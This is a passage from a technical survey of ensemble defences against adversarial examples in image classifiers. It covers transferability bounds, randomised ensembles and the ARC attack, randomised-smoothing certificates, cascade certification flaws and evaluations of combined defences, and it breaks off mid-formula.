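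Neural networks are not linear, so a gradient describes the loss only near one input. *TRS* (2021), a paper named after its training method, Transferability Reduced Smooth, proves bounds on transfer that take this into account. It measures two properties of a pair of models, F and G. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between their loss gradients at the same input and label. The bounds use its smallest and largest values over all inputs and labels, written here as S_min and S_max. The other property is smoothness. A model is β-smooth if

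‖∇L(x₁, y) − ∇L(x₂, y)‖ ≤ β · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

for every pair of inputs, so its gradient cannot turn or grow faster than β allows. A linear loss has β = 0, and a larger β means a less smooth model.

The main theorems concern targeted attacks with an ℓ2 budget of ε. An attack computed on F transfers if both models classify the clean input correctly and both give the attacker's chosen label to the perturbed one. The lower bound has the form

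P(transfer) ≥ C − k · √(1 − S_min),

where C and k depend on the models' clean error rates, the attack's success against F, the budget and β. If the gradients point the same way everywhere, the second term vanishes. Accurate, smooth models with similar gradients therefore have to share adversarial examples, provided that C is well above zero.

The upper bound is the one a defender wants to lower:

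P(transfer) ≤ (R_F + R_G) / (L_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε²).

R_F and R_G are the models' average losses on clean data, L_min is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's label on any input, and B is the maximum gradient length. The bound holds only when the denominator is positive. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the two gradients. It appears because one perturbation cannot align fully with two gradients that point in different directions, and the best compromise is the direction halfway between them. The same factor appears in the linear case, where fooling the average of two members requires a perturbation of size m/√((1 + s)/2).

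To compare the terms using invented numbers, suppose the clean losses add up to 0.2, L_min is 4 and εB is 1. If the models are smooth, with βε² = 0.2, the bound is 11.1% for identical gradients and 9.6% for gradients at right angles. If the models are less smooth, with βε² = 1.5, the bounds rise to 40% and 25%. In this example, smoothness affects the bound more than the angle between the gradients does.

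Neither bound is likely to give a useful figure for a real network. S_min, S_max and L_min are all worst cases over the whole input space, so a single unusual input can make them uninformative. For example, if either model already confidently gives one image the attacker's label, L_min is almost zero and the upper bound no longer applies. The theorems are more useful for showing which properties matter and the direction of their effect.

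Gradients at right angles are not enough to stop one perturbation from fooling two models. Two decision boundaries can follow the same diagonal line as staircases of tiny steps, with one running horizontally wherever the other runs vertically. Their gradients are then at right angles almost everywhere, yet any perturbation that goes well past one boundary also crosses the other. This cannot happen with smooth models, because their gradients cannot turn so sharply.

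An experiment in the same paper fits this explanation. An ensemble trained only to make its members' gradients differ kept 56.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the fast gradient sign method at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02, but 0.0% against 50 steps of PGD at half that budget. A single step uses only the gradient at the original image, where training had made the members differ. An attack that recomputes the gradient as it moves can find directions that the members share. The full training method therefore also penalises large gradients around each image, with much better results on the same test.

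### Choosing a member at random

A defender can also pick one member at random for each input and return its answer. This randomised ensemble needs no more computation than a single model because it runs only one network per input. The attacker knows the members and their probabilities but not which one will answer. Researchers measure the ensemble's adversarial risk, which is its expected error rate under the best attack, or one minus its robust accuracy. Because this risk is an average over draws, it doesn't account for repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds half the time, an attacker who tries ten times has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once.

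*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which choosing between classifiers at random helps the defender. Half of the data lies at the point 0 on a line and has a negative label. The other half has a positive label and is divided equally between −1 and +1. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. One classifier answers "positive" to the left of −½ and the other to the right of +½. Each is wrong on a quarter of the clean data and on all of it under attack. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between them, the attacker has to move a point at 0 either left or right, and each move fools only one classifier. The attacker can still fool both classifiers on the positive points by moving them to 0. The expected error rate under attack therefore falls from 1 to ¾.

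This treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, had studied such a game for two classes, with an attacker who is penalised for changing inputs. They proved that it has no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning no pair of fixed strategies that neither side would want to change. Whatever fixed classifier the defender chooses, another classifier does better against the best attack on it, and the attacker then does better by switching to a different attack.

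They also proved that the defender can improve on any fixed classifier by mixing it with a second one, chosen as the best response to attacks on the first. This result depends on the attacker incurring a penalty for changing an input. Suppose the penalty is equal to 0.3 of a success and the original classifier is used 80% of the time. An attack that fools only the second classifier succeeds 20% of the time, which is too rarely to make up for the penalty. An attack that fools only the original classifier has a net gain of 0.5 instead of 0.7. The mixture therefore makes the old attacks less valuable without making any new ones worthwhile. As the penalty shrinks, the original classifier has to be used almost every time for this to work, and the guaranteed advantage disappears.

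Meunier and colleagues removed the penalty and let the attacker use random strategies too. They proved that the lowest risk a defender can guarantee through random choice equals the highest risk an attacker can guarantee without seeing the classifier first. Approximate mixed equilibria therefore always exist, in which both sides choose at random and neither can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its strategy. In the example on the line, with only those two classifiers available, at equilibrium the attacker moves each point at 0 left or right with equal probability.

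This theorem proves that a best random strategy exists, or at least one arbitrarily close to it, but not that its risk is low. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was a little over one percentage point higher for mixtures of adversarially trained networks than for a single one, and training a mixture of two took about four times as long.

### Why early tests overstated the gains

Pinot and colleagues had reported a much larger gain. They combined an adversarially trained network with a second network trained in the ordinary way on adversarial examples against the first. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255, the pair kept 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. The test looked careful because it used an adaptive version of PGD that computed the expected loss over both members exactly.

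*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that maximizing the expected loss is the wrong way to attack a randomized ensemble. For linear members, the gradient of the expected loss is a weighted sum of the members' gradients, so PGD in effect attacks a blended classifier that may not be in the ensemble. Suppose two linear members have equal margins m, gradients at right angles and equal odds of being chosen, and the attacker has a budget of 1.2m. The attacker can fool either member alone, so the true robust accuracy is at most 50%. But PGD that starts from the original image moves in a direction halfway between the two gradients, which lowers each score by only 0.85m and fools neither member, so the ensemble appears to be 100% robust.

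The error can be larger with more members. For nine such members and a budget of 2.9m, the blended attack still fools none of them, but a perturbation of length 2.83m fools eight, so the true accuracy is 11%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), an attack that counts fooled members directly. It goes through the members in order, starting with the one the ensemble uses most. For each member, it approximates the network as linear, estimates the distance to the nearest decision boundary, and adds a step toward that boundary long enough to cross it. It keeps the step only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise, and it repeats this process in small steps within the budget. For two-class linear members that all classify an input correctly, they proved that ARC finds a perturbation that fools at least one member whenever such a perturbation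 exists. PGD lacks this guarantee, though ARC is not guaranteed to find the perturbation that fools the most members.

They rebuilt the defence of Pinot and colleagues with five network architectures. With ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, the ensemble's robust accuracy was 61.1% under adaptive PGD and 40.7% under ARC, while the adversarially trained network alone kept 45.7% under PGD. Under ARC, the ensemble did worse than the single network for all five architectures and on three other datasets, including ImageNet. When PGD was given ten random restarts, the measured accuracy rose slightly, to 63.0%, because restarts select perturbations with a high expected loss rather than those that fool the most members.

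The robust accuracy of 61.1% could not have been right. The adversarially trained network made about nine in ten predictions, and PGD could fool it on 54.3% of the images. The second network had no robustness, as Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) note in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*. An attacker who targets the first network wherever it is vulnerable, and the second everywhere else, causes an expected error of at least 0.9 × 54.3% + 0.1 × 45.7%, or about 53%. Robust accuracy could therefore not exceed about 47%, even if no perturbation fooled both networks.

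The 2022 paper also tested three networks trained with DVERGE, a method that pushes ensemble members to rely on different non-robust features. Each network withstood about 87% of the attacks aimed at the others but almost none of those aimed at itself. If every perturbation could fool only one member, choosing among the three at random would keep roughly two-thirds of the clean accuracy. Adaptive PGD reduced accuracy to 43.4% at 8/255, and ARC reduced it to 14.9%, so single perturbations must often have fooled two or three members at once. This can happen even when attacks transfer poorly between members. For two linear members with gradients at right angles, an attack on one leaves the other's score unchanged, but a perturbation only 1.41 times as long fools both.

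Even ARC's figures are upper bounds on robustness. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) warned that attacking the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective. It also proved that finding the best attack is NP-hard in general when the number of classifiers grows with the dimension of the data, even if all of them are linear, so no efficient method is likely to solve every case of the problem. *Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) identified two properties that an attack on a randomised ensemble should have and showed that existing attacks do not have both.

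### When random choice helps

The theorems in favour of random choice and the failed defence are compatible, because random choice helps only under certain conditions. The 2023 paper by Dbouk and Shanbhag gives the exact condition for two members. Let their adversarial risks be η₁ and η₂, and let p be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either member but not both with one perturbation. Random choice beats the better member if and only if

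p > |η₁ − η₂|.

When this condition holds, the defender does best by picking each member with equal probability, and the risk is ½(η₁ + η₂ − p). Two members with risks of 0.5 and 0.6 and a p of 0.3 give a risk of 0.4. If p were only 0.05, the defender should always use the better member. The defence of Pinot and colleagues paired a fairly robust network with one whose risk was 1, which made the condition very hard to meet.

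Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) extended this to any number of members in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*. For each input, they take the total probability of the members an attacker could fool one at a time and subtract the largest total that a single perturbation can fool. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which one player has to guess which side of a coin the other has chosen. The risk of a randomised ensemble equals the average risk of its members minus the average gap. Random choice therefore beats the best member only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk.

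Although choosing among the members at random can beat the best member, the same paper proves that, with two classes, some fixed weighted vote of the members is always at least as robust as the random choice. In the example on the line, a rule that answers "positive" only if both classifiers do will never give that answer, so it is wrong on half of the data whatever the attacker does. Its risk is ½, compared with ¾ for choosing between the classifiers by tossing a coin. In the linear case, with nine members whose gradients are at right angles and an attack budget of 2m, random choice has a risk of 4/9, while the average of the members' scores still gives the right answer.

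This is consistent with Pinot and colleagues, who penalize the attacker for changing an input. Without that penalty, every attack with some chance of success is worth making, and a random rule for two classes loses its advantage over the best fixed rule. In practice, a defender may still prefer to choose a member at random, because a weighted vote requires running every member and the best fixed rule may be hard to find.

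With three or more classes, choosing at random can give a lower risk than any fixed rule. Suppose three equally likely points of different classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the attacker can move each one just far enough to reach the midpoints of its two sides. A fixed rule assigns one class to each midpoint, so it is wrong for at least one of the two corners that can reach it. Since any two corners share a midpoint, the rule can protect at most one corner, and its risk is at least 2/3. A rule that chooses between the two possible classes at each midpoint with equal probability is wrong half the time, so its risk is 1/2.

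The defender can build this rule from two classifiers. One assigns each midpoint to the corner clockwise from it, and the other to the corner anticlockwise from it. Each classifier alone has a risk of 1, but no single perturbation fools both. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs several data distributions with significant gains of this kind and identifies three structural conditions that the data must meet. Natural images may or may not come close to meeting them.

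A fixed rule can still approximate a random one. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a defender can draw the random choices in advance, keep them and take a majority vote. With enough draws, the vote's adversarial loss is likely to be closely related to the original random classifier's. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks, but the defender must run the classifier once for each draw.

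For real networks, the best evidence comes from BARRE, a training method that Dbouk and Shanbhag designed around their 2023 theorems. It starts with an adversarially trained network and trains each new member on attacks against the whole ensemble, itself included, so that every member has some defence. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a random choice among five ResNet-20 networks kept 47.4% accuracy under ARC, compared with 42.0% for one network. Five networks that differed only in their random starting points kept 45.8%, so most of the gain did not depend on BARRE.

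These gains are far below the theoretical limit. If the members' risks in increasing order are η₁ to η_M, the risk of a randomised ensemble cannot be lower than the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3 and so on up to η_M/M. With five members as robust as the first network, the risk could be no lower than 0.58/5, so robust accuracy could be at most about 88%. The ensemble would reach this limit only if no perturbation fooled two members. Dbouk and Shanbhag attribute the difficulty of approaching it to the transfer of adversarial perturbations between members.

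Choosing a network at random did save computation. With four ResNet-18 networks, BARRE kept 52.1% accuracy while running one network per image. A fixed ensemble that averages the scores of all four networks, trained with a method called MRBoost, reached almost the same accuracy with four times the computation. In theory, a randomised ensemble is also never less robust than its worst member, but averaging scores doesn't guarantee this, even if every member is robust on its own.

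## Proven guarantees for ensembles and multimodal models

A proven guarantee, or certificate, holds against every attack within the certified radius. Randomised smoothing, the main way to get one for large networks, resembles an ensemble because it runs one network on many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote.

### A vote over noisy copies

To classify an image x, smoothing adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the network f on the result, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often. Let pA be the probability of that class under the noise and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

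R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change the answer of g. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28. With two classes, pB is 1 − pA and the formula reduces to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). If σ is 0.5, a pA of 0.90 gives a certified radius of 0.64, and a pA of 0.95 gives 0.82.

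The theorem holds because a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and f gives the same answers in the overlap. Of all networks with the observed pA, the one that loses the most votes is a linear classifier whose decision boundary is perpendicular to δ. Its share of correct votes falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example with a pA of 0.90, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves at least 61% of the votes. At length 0.64 the guaranteed share falls to 50%, and the majority vote can change. Because the proof covers the worst possible network, it needs no assumptions about f. No larger radius can be proved from pA and pB alone.

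Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses a lower confidence bound, which limits the radius. If all of 10,000 copies receive the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.9993, which gives a two-class radius of at most about 3.2σ. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify.

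### Several networks inside the vote

The base classifier f can itself be an ensemble that averages its members' scores, and the same theorem applies. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, explain why this tends to enlarge the radius. Consider the margin, the score of the leading class minus that of the runner-up. The noise makes the margin vary from copy to copy, and a copy votes for the runner-up when the margin falls below zero. Averaging k networks leaves the mean margin about the same but multiplies its variance by

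(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k,

where ζ is the correlation between the members' margins. This is the expression that gave the squared length of an ensemble's average gradient, with correlation in place of cosine similarity. It has the same kind of limit, since the variance never falls below ζ times its original value.

Suppose there are two classes, σ is 0.5, and one network's margin is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of 1. Then pA is 0.84 and the radius is 0.50. Averaging ten such networks whose margins have a correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard deviation to 0.74, which raises pA to 0.91 and the radius to 0.67. Even an unlimited number of networks would raise the radius only to 0.71. Drawing more noisy copies for a single network would not raise its pA, only estimate it more precisely. When the mean margin is negative, averaging makes wrong answers more consistent, so it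 helps on inputs that the members tend to get right.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ensembles of 3 to 10 networks had an average certified radius 5% to 21% larger than that of their strongest member. Networks that differed only in their random seeds were varied enough to produce a gain. Horváth and colleagues also reduced computation by running the full ensemble only when a few members disagreed, and by stopping early once an input had clearly passed or failed at a chosen radius. Stopping early cut the number of samples by a factor of up to 55.

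Gains from plain averaging are modest, however. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.5, one smoothed network reached 21.9% and an average of three reached 24.2%. To find out what a better ensemble would need, they derived conditions on the members' gradients and margins. Let m be the average margin between the right class and a particular wrong one, now measured in probabilities, and let ḡ be the average gradient of that margin. Let β limit how fast each member's gradients can change. The ensemble withstands every perturbation of length up to r if, for every wrong class,

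‖ḡ‖ ≤ m/r − βr,

and it can do so only if

‖ḡ‖ ≤ m/r + βr.

An ensemble is more robust when its margins are large and its members' gradients partly cancel. When β is 0, the two conditions coincide and give r = m/‖ḡ‖, the size of the smallest perturbation that fools an average of linear models.

For ordinary networks, β is so large that the conditions can settle almost no cases. Smoothing limits β to 2/σ², which is still 8 when σ is 0.5. Since a margin between probabilities can't exceed 1, the first condition fails for every radius above 0.35, however good the ensemble. Yang and colleagues therefore used the conditions to design a training method that rewards members for having different gradients and large margins on noisy images. They certified the resulting ensembles with the ordinary smoothing formula. An ensemble of three networks trained this way reached a certified accuracy of 30.3%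 at a radius of 1.5 and 20.3% at a radius of 2.0, where the best earlier result was 16.0%.

### CEAR

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more recent smoothed ensemble, Certified Ensemble Adversarial Robustness. A teacher network first labels the training images with probabilities instead of single classes, softened by a parameter called the temperature. Five student networks then learn from these labels on noisy images. Each student has a different temperature and its own noise level, drawn from within 50% of a base value. These differences are meant to give the students different weaknesses. At test time the system adds noise to the input and combines the students' outputs in one of two main ways. The first takes the geometric median of their probability vectors, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, so that one distorted output can't dominate.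 The second takes an average that gives more weight to students with higher certified accuracy on separate validation images.

The only thing CEAR proves is the theorem of Cohen and colleagues with an ensemble as the base classifier. Nothing in the proof depends on the teacher, the temperatures or the varied noise, and it does not establish that they enlarge the radius. The evidence for them is experimental. The baselines were a single smoothed network and an earlier smoothed ensemble with learned weights, called SWEEN. The following table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the best noise level for each method and radius, and the best of six CEAR variants:

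| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One smoothed network | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| SWEEN | 46% | 20% | 9% |
| CEAR | 51% | 25% | 15% |

The median worked better at small radii and the weighted average at large ones. CEAR beats both baselines throughout, although choosing among six variants slightly inflates its results. The baselines are also weak. At a radius of 1.5, the single network of Yang and colleagues had already reached 21.9% and their trained ensemble 30.3%, about twice CEAR's figure. The papers' training set-ups differ, but CEAR's results do not show that it improves on the best smoothed ensembles. The tables also contain at least one error. For the single network on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, certified accuracy rises from 7% at a radius of 0.4 to 9% at 0.5, which is impossible because any image certified at the larger radius is also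 certified at the smaller one.

Sadig and colleagues also attacked the networks with three gradient-based methods from the AutoAttack family. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the attacks succeeded against 46% of images for CEAR, 60% for SWEEN and 97% for the single network. But the attacks on the ensembles targeted one member at a time, so the ensemble figures measure how well those attacks transfer to the whole ensemble. An attack on all the members together would probably succeed more often. CEAR also adds noise at test time to obscure gradients, so gradient masking probably explains part of its lower figure. Its certificates don't have this problem, because they come from counting votes and don't depend on any attack.

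### Joint certification without noise

Some methods certify robustness without random noise. They calculate a region that contains every output the network could produce within the perturbation budget, and check that the correct class scores highest everywhere in it. The region is usually larger than necessary, so these methods may fail to certify a robust input, but they never certify a non-robust one.

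*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) extended this to ensembles under three consensus rules. For unanimity, the aim is to prove that no single perturbation makes all the members give the same wrong answer. Certifying one member is enough, but this misses cases in which each member is vulnerable to a different perturbation. Averaging allows a stronger check because it is linear, so the ensemble can be treated as one large network and certified with an existing tool. The result carries over to unanimity, because if the right class has a higher average score than a wrong one, at least one member must also score it above that wrong class. Under unanimity, however, an input counts as robust even if the attacker can make the system abstain.

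They tested this on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, training each member to protect particular digits. Certified accuracy rose from 72.7% for a single network protecting all digits to 78.1% for the best average of two networks, 85.3% for five and 85.6% for ten. Requiring all ten to agree gave 85.4% certified accuracy and a 0.1% error rate on clean images, but rejected 9.7% of them. Majority voting was much harder to certify. With five networks, certifying each member separately worked for almost no images, because each was robust for only some digits.

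Single networks that Wong and colleagues trained in 2018 did better than any of these ensembles, with certified accuracies of about 95% on the same dataset and budget. The ensemble gains may partly reflect a weak starting point, or the extra capacity of five or ten networks. The calculations also scaled badly, and Jonas and Evans reported results only for small networks. According to *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019), averaging helps this kind of certificate when the members' sensitivities cancel, but equal weights don't guarantee that they will when there are only a few models.

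### The error in cascades of certified models

A cascade combines certified models by running them in a fixed order and returning the answer of the first one that can certify its prediction, along with that model's certificate. If none can, it returns the last model's answer without a certificate. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, proved that the cascade's certificates can be false even when every member's certificates are correct.

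Suppose the inputs are points on a line and the attacker can move a point by up to 1. Model A labels points below 3 "cat" and points above 3 "dog". Model B does the same with a boundary at 0. Each model certifies points that lie more than 1 from its own boundary. At 1.9, model A can certify "cat", so the cascade returns "cat" with a certificate. At 2.1, model A is too close to its boundary, so the cascade moves on to model B, which certifies "dog". Each certificate is correct for its own model, but the cascade returns it as a guarantee that the cascade's answer won't change within a distance of 1, and these two points are only 0.2 apart. An attacker can change the cascade's answer by changing which model it uses, even if no model's answer changes.

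Mangal and colleagues used this principle to build an attack and tested it on the cascades published by Wong and colleagues. One MNIST cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 96.3% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The attack broke 88.7% of those certificates and left 11.2% of the test images correctly classified, whereas the best member alone had a valid certified accuracy of 95.5%. On CIFAR-10 the attack broke a smaller share of the claimed certificates, between 2.7% and 17.7%, though a stronger attack might break more.

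Weighted voting can avoid the error. In the rule that Mangal and colleagues proved correct, the ensemble certifies the winning label only if its certified votes outnumber all uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any other label. If five equally weighted members cast three certified votes for "stop", one certified vote for "speed limit" and one uncertified vote, the ensemble certifies "stop", since 3 is more than 2. Only the uncertified member can change its answer within the budget, so "stop" wins by at least three votes to two.

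A majority vote can be certified as robust on more images than any of its members. For example, if three models are each correct and certified on 50 of 100 images, and 75 of the images are each covered by two models, the vote is certified on those 75. The models must be robust on different images but still overlap enough to form majorities, which Mangal and colleagues found hard to achieve on realistic datasets.

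### MMCert and altered parts of several modalities

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) provides a certificate against an attacker who can alter a depth map or a soundtrack as well as images, a case that certificates for images don't cover. It treats each modality as a collection of elements, such as pixels or frames. An attacker with complete knowledge of the model may change up to r₁ elements of the first modality and up to r₂ of the second in any way. Other versions of the certificate cover attackers who add or delete elements.

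MMCert repeatedly draws a small random sample of k₁ elements from the first modality and k₂ from the second, runs the model on each sample, and takes a vote. Its guarantee depends on how often a sample contains no altered elements. If modality i has n_i elements, the probability of this is

q = [C(n₁ − r₁, k₁) / C(n₁, k₁)] × [C(n₂ − r₂, k₂) / C(n₂, k₂)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. The attack can't affect a vote based on such a sample. At worst, the leading class loses a share 1 − q of the votes and the runner-up gains the same share, so apart from small rounding terms the answer is safe if

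pA − pB ≥ 2(1 − q).

One test of MMCert used a model that recognises emotions from 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames. Each sample kept 5 video frames and 1,000 audio frames. When the attacker could modify eight frames in each modality, MMCert certified correct answers for more than 40% of the test inputs, while the baseline, randomised ablation, certified none. Randomised ablation samples from one combined list of frames, so it cannot use a separate sampling rate for each modality. When the attacker could modify ten frames in each modality, MMCert also certified none, but it still certified over 40% when the attacker could only add frames and over 60% when the attacker could only delete them.

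The formula explains the sudden drop. With eight modified frames, q is 0.61 and the leading class needs a lead of 0.78. With ten, it needs a lead of 0.93. Wang and colleagues drew only 100 samples per input, and at their confidence level even 100 identical votes prove a lead of only about 0.83, so no input could have been certified at ten frames, however robust the model was. The baseline needed a lead of about 0.92 with eight frames altered in each modality, so it could not certify any input either. More samples would probably narrow the gap between the two methods, but separate sampling rates do have an advantage. MMCert also beat the baseline in a second test, on finding the road in camera and depth images. When the attacker could alter more of one modality, taking fewer elements from it and more from the other gave better certificates.

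Eight frames are about 7% of the video but only 0.01% of the audio, so the guarantee covers far less than a replaced soundtrack. If an attacker controls an entire sensor, every sample contains altered elements, so q is 0 and MMCert gives no guarantee, even though this is the situation where a second sensor would be most valuable.

### Joint guarantees for images and text

Gaussian noise suits images, but text needs a different kind, such as replacing words at random. One could certify each modality separately, but the two certificates would not guarantee robustness to an attack on both. If 90% of the noisy copies vote for the right answer, an attack on the image alone might reduce this to 61%, and an attack on the text alone to 60%. Either attack leaves a majority, but together they could reduce the share to 31% if their losses add.

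Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, derived a certificate that covers changes to an image and its text at once. They tested it on a safety filter, using memes whose image and text were each acceptable alone but unsafe together. Among 100 examples where at least one method gave a certificate, the joint method certified an average image radius of 3.76, even with one token (a word fragment) added to the text. Smoothing the image alone gave 3.99 but did not protect the text. The joint method also tolerated an average of 3.07 added tokens, compared with 3.26 for smoothing the text alone. An MMCert-style method certified none of these examples, because it uses a small sample of each modality, which rarely preserves a meaning that depends on the combination.

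These image radii are large because the filter reports "unsafe" whenever the estimated probability of that answer exceeds 0.0046%. With σ equal to 1, an input that half of the noisy copies classify as unsafe gets an image radius of 3.9 when nobody alters the text, whereas an ordinary majority vote would give it a radius of zero. The certificate covers attempts to make unsafe content pass but not attempts to trigger false alarms, which the low threshold makes easier. At an image radius of 0.5 and three added tokens, the method certified 36% to 38% of the unsafe examples, and with five or more tokens it certified almost none. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that certifying a whole system that merges modalities and generates text is still difficult.

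### Small radii, fixed norms and high costs

On ImageNet, the smoothed networks of Cohen and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The noise used for smoothing also reduced accuracy on clean images, to 67%, 57% and 44% for the networks that did best at those radii. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 can change one pixel value by the full brightness range, or 1,000 values by about 8/255 each. Changing every value of a standard 224-by-224-pixel image by 4/255, the usual ℓ∞ limit, produces an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1, so an ℓ2 certificate would need that radius to cover every perturbation within the limit. Even a certificate that large would not cover a sticker, a rotation or a new viewpoint.

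Certificates also take a lot of computation. The joint image and text method needs 10,000 runs of the model for each estimate, and a full set of certificates for one input took about 500 seconds on an H100, a data-centre processor. A faster version took 44 seconds but reduced the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55. Using an ensemble inside the vote multiplies the computation again, unless the system can skip some members.

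*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces most of this work with a quick test, such as whether the model's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. The method sets the threshold using a sample of typical inputs, so that on average no more than a chosen share of future inputs pass the test despite having a prediction that an attacker has changed. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of images with 2,000 runs each. The quick test approved 56.1% with 51 runs, 50 of them to choose the label. Using full smoothing on the images that failed the test raised the approved share to 72.4%, with an average of 829 runs. The limit on wrong approvals was 5%, and the measured rate was 2.3%.

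The test is quick because its guarantee is weaker. An ordinary certificate applies to one input, while Zargarbashi and colleagues limit the average error over inputs that resemble the sample. This suits a system in which attackers can't choose which images to alter. Attackers who can choose may concentrate on images where the quick test fails, and the 5% limit would no longer apply to those attacks.

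## Benchmark experiments with ensembles of separate networks

Certificates take a lot of computation and cover only small perturbations, so most researchers test an ensemble by attacking it and counting the images it still classifies correctly. Two of the ensembles below classified about half of the attacked images correctly in their designers' tests, but almost none under other researchers' attacks.

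### Combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. One combination they attacked was feature squeezing, which runs a network on three versions of each image: the original, a copy with fewer brightness levels, and a copy smoothed by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Reducing the brightness levels removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. The system rejects the image if the class probabilities for any two versions differ by more than a threshold. Its designers had reported that it distinguished clean from adversarial images with 99.74% accuracy, but the attacks in that test were not designed to evade the defence.

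He and colleagues searched for an image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(x′),

where J is a penalty that falls as the system approaches a wrong answer, and c sets the weight of that penalty against the size of the change. This measures how large a perturbation the attacker needs, instead of accuracy at a fixed budget. Rounding the brightness levels leaves no useful gradient, so they computed gradients from the original and smoothed versions only, then checked each intermediate image against the whole system. The attack on the combined system succeeded on every image they tried. The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the successful perturbations, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

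| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Fewer brightness levels alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Full feature squeezing | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, the combination required perturbations 23% larger than the better of its two components did. On CIFAR-10, it appeared weaker than the brightness reduction alone. An image that gets past the full system usually also has to fool the network after the brightness reduction, so the figure of 0.945 probably means that the attack on the brightness reduction alone did not find the smallest perturbation.

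He and colleagues also attacked an ensemble of specialists for MNIST. It has one network that recognises all ten digits and 20 that each recognise a subset, chosen according to which digits attacks tend to confuse. Eleven of the 21 networks can vote for any given digit, and the system is fully confident only when all eleven agree. The attack added up the penalties for all eleven and found, for every image, a perturbation that made them agree on a randomly chosen wrong digit. The average perturbation size was 2.50, or 1.8 times the 1.38 needed for an undefended network. The linear calculation for averaged scores would have predicted a factor of 3.3 if the eleven gradients had been at right angles to one another. Even the factor of 1.8 overstates the ensemble's advantage, because the attack on the undefended network could settle for any wrong digit, which is easier than reaching a chosen one.

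Finally, they combined three detectors that different researchers had designed independently, and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. Evading all three on CIFAR-10 raised the average perturbation from 0.11 to 0.18, but the perturbation was still invisible. The detectors' weaknesses overlapped. One detector, which examined the network's last hidden layer, missed 96% of the images designed to evade one of the other detectors and 92% of those designed to evade the other, so it added little protection. Images designed to evade this detector got past the others only about a fifth of the time.

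### Diverse scores on the wrong classes

Nobody had trained the parts of these combinations to fail on different perturbations. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained all the members together, with a term in the loss that rewards them for disagreeing about which wrong class is most likely. The method is called adaptive diversity promoting, or ADP, and it is the Ensemble Diversity defence that Tramèr and colleagues later attacked. It minimises

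Σ CE_k − α · H(F) − β · log(ED),

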